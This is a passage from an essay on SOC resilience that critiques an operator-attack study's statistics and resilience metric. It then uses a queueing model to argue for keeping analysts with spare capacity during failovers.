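Experience helped operators recognise the attack but made no noticeable difference to the repair, which followed a set procedure. The experts often used clues that didn't appear on the screen, such as subtle changes in noise. Simone and colleagues suggest adding such clues to the display and estimating the water level from the flow in and out, so that operators can check a suspicious sensor. A SOC could similarly compare the number of logins its detectors receive with the number the login service reports.

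The evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹²⁰, but not the number of participants. Each test compared 500 simulated runs, which a program created by randomly combining recordings of real operators. Running the program longer could make the p-values smaller without adding any participants. The differences may well be real, but the experiment can't establish how far they apply to other operators.

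Some of the slowest novices kept the plant's output surprisingly high in the water-level scenario. Simone and colleagues suggest that novices may have improvised more flexibly than experts, or may have done nothing while the remaining automatic controls kept the plant fairly stable. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Waiting was harmful in the pressure scenario, where output fell clearly when novices took more than about 350 seconds to notice the problem.

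### Vague measures, single cases and idle analysts

That odd result points to a common criticism of the field, which is that resilience is hard to measure. Simone and colleagues scored it as:

R = (A_normal − |A_normal − A_disrupted|) ÷ A_normal

A_normal is the area under a graph of normal performance, such as the total water produced over the period, and A_disrupted is the area during the attack. If the plant normally produces 100 litres and the attack cuts this to 40, R is 40/100, or 0.4. But a service that runs at half capacity for an hour gets the same score as one that works normally for 30 minutes and then stops for 30, although a hospital would probably find the second much worse. The score also doesn't show whether operators adapted well or were lucky. Simone and colleagues acknowledge that recent research has criticised this kind of measure, but defend it as a simple starting point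 that needs other measures alongside it.

*Tales from the VOID* (Nash, 2022) used public incident reports to argue that a familiar measure, the average time taken to resolve incidents, is unreliable. One long outage can dominate the average, and it may rise when a company prevents its easy incidents, because the harder ones remain.

Vagueness also makes it easy to explain any result afterwards. An observer can call a team resilient if it copes and brittle if it fails. A SOC can avoid this by choosing narrow measures in advance, such as how long it takes to notice a missing data source, how many scheduled actions an analyst can correctly predict, and how quickly she can undo 100 isolations. These don't add up to a single score, but each can show that a design is getting worse.

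Critics can also object that much of the evidence consists of case studies, often written after a disaster by people who know how it ended. Researchers in the field usually reply that cases reveal mechanisms that averages hide. ACM Queue, a magazine for software professionals, presents incidents as chances to correct an organisation's beliefs about its own capacity to adapt. That is a good reason to study cases, and one well-documented failure is enough to show that a kill switch can cause an outage. But showing that a resilient design reduces outages overall would require comparing similar teams with and without the design, which is easier to do in rehearsals than by waiting for real incidents.

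The most practical objection is the cost of spare capacity. Analysts who aren't busy look like waste, particularly when most SOCs can't keep up with their alerts. But waiting times rise steeply as spare time disappears. In a standard queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and a shift handles them one at a time, the average time until an alert is finished is:

time = 1 ÷ (alerts the shift can handle per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

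For the night shift that can triage 20 alerts an hour:

| Alerts arriving per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time until an alert is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 7.5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |

Raising the load from 80% to 95% of capacity makes the average alert take four times as long, even on an ordinary night. When a failover brings 80 alerts an hour, none of these staffing levels is enough. Spare time then helps mainly because the queue is short when the failover starts, which gives the team longer to find help.

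Analysts can provide spare capacity by spending part of each shift on useful work they can drop at once, such as tuning detectors, auditing closed alerts or practising without the AI tool. A company can also train a few network engineers to triage alerts and agree in advance when the SOC may call on them. This costs less than hiring enough analysts for the worst night of the year, but the engineers can't help if they're busy with the same incident. They usually are during a failover, so at least some helpers should come from teams that don't run the payment service.
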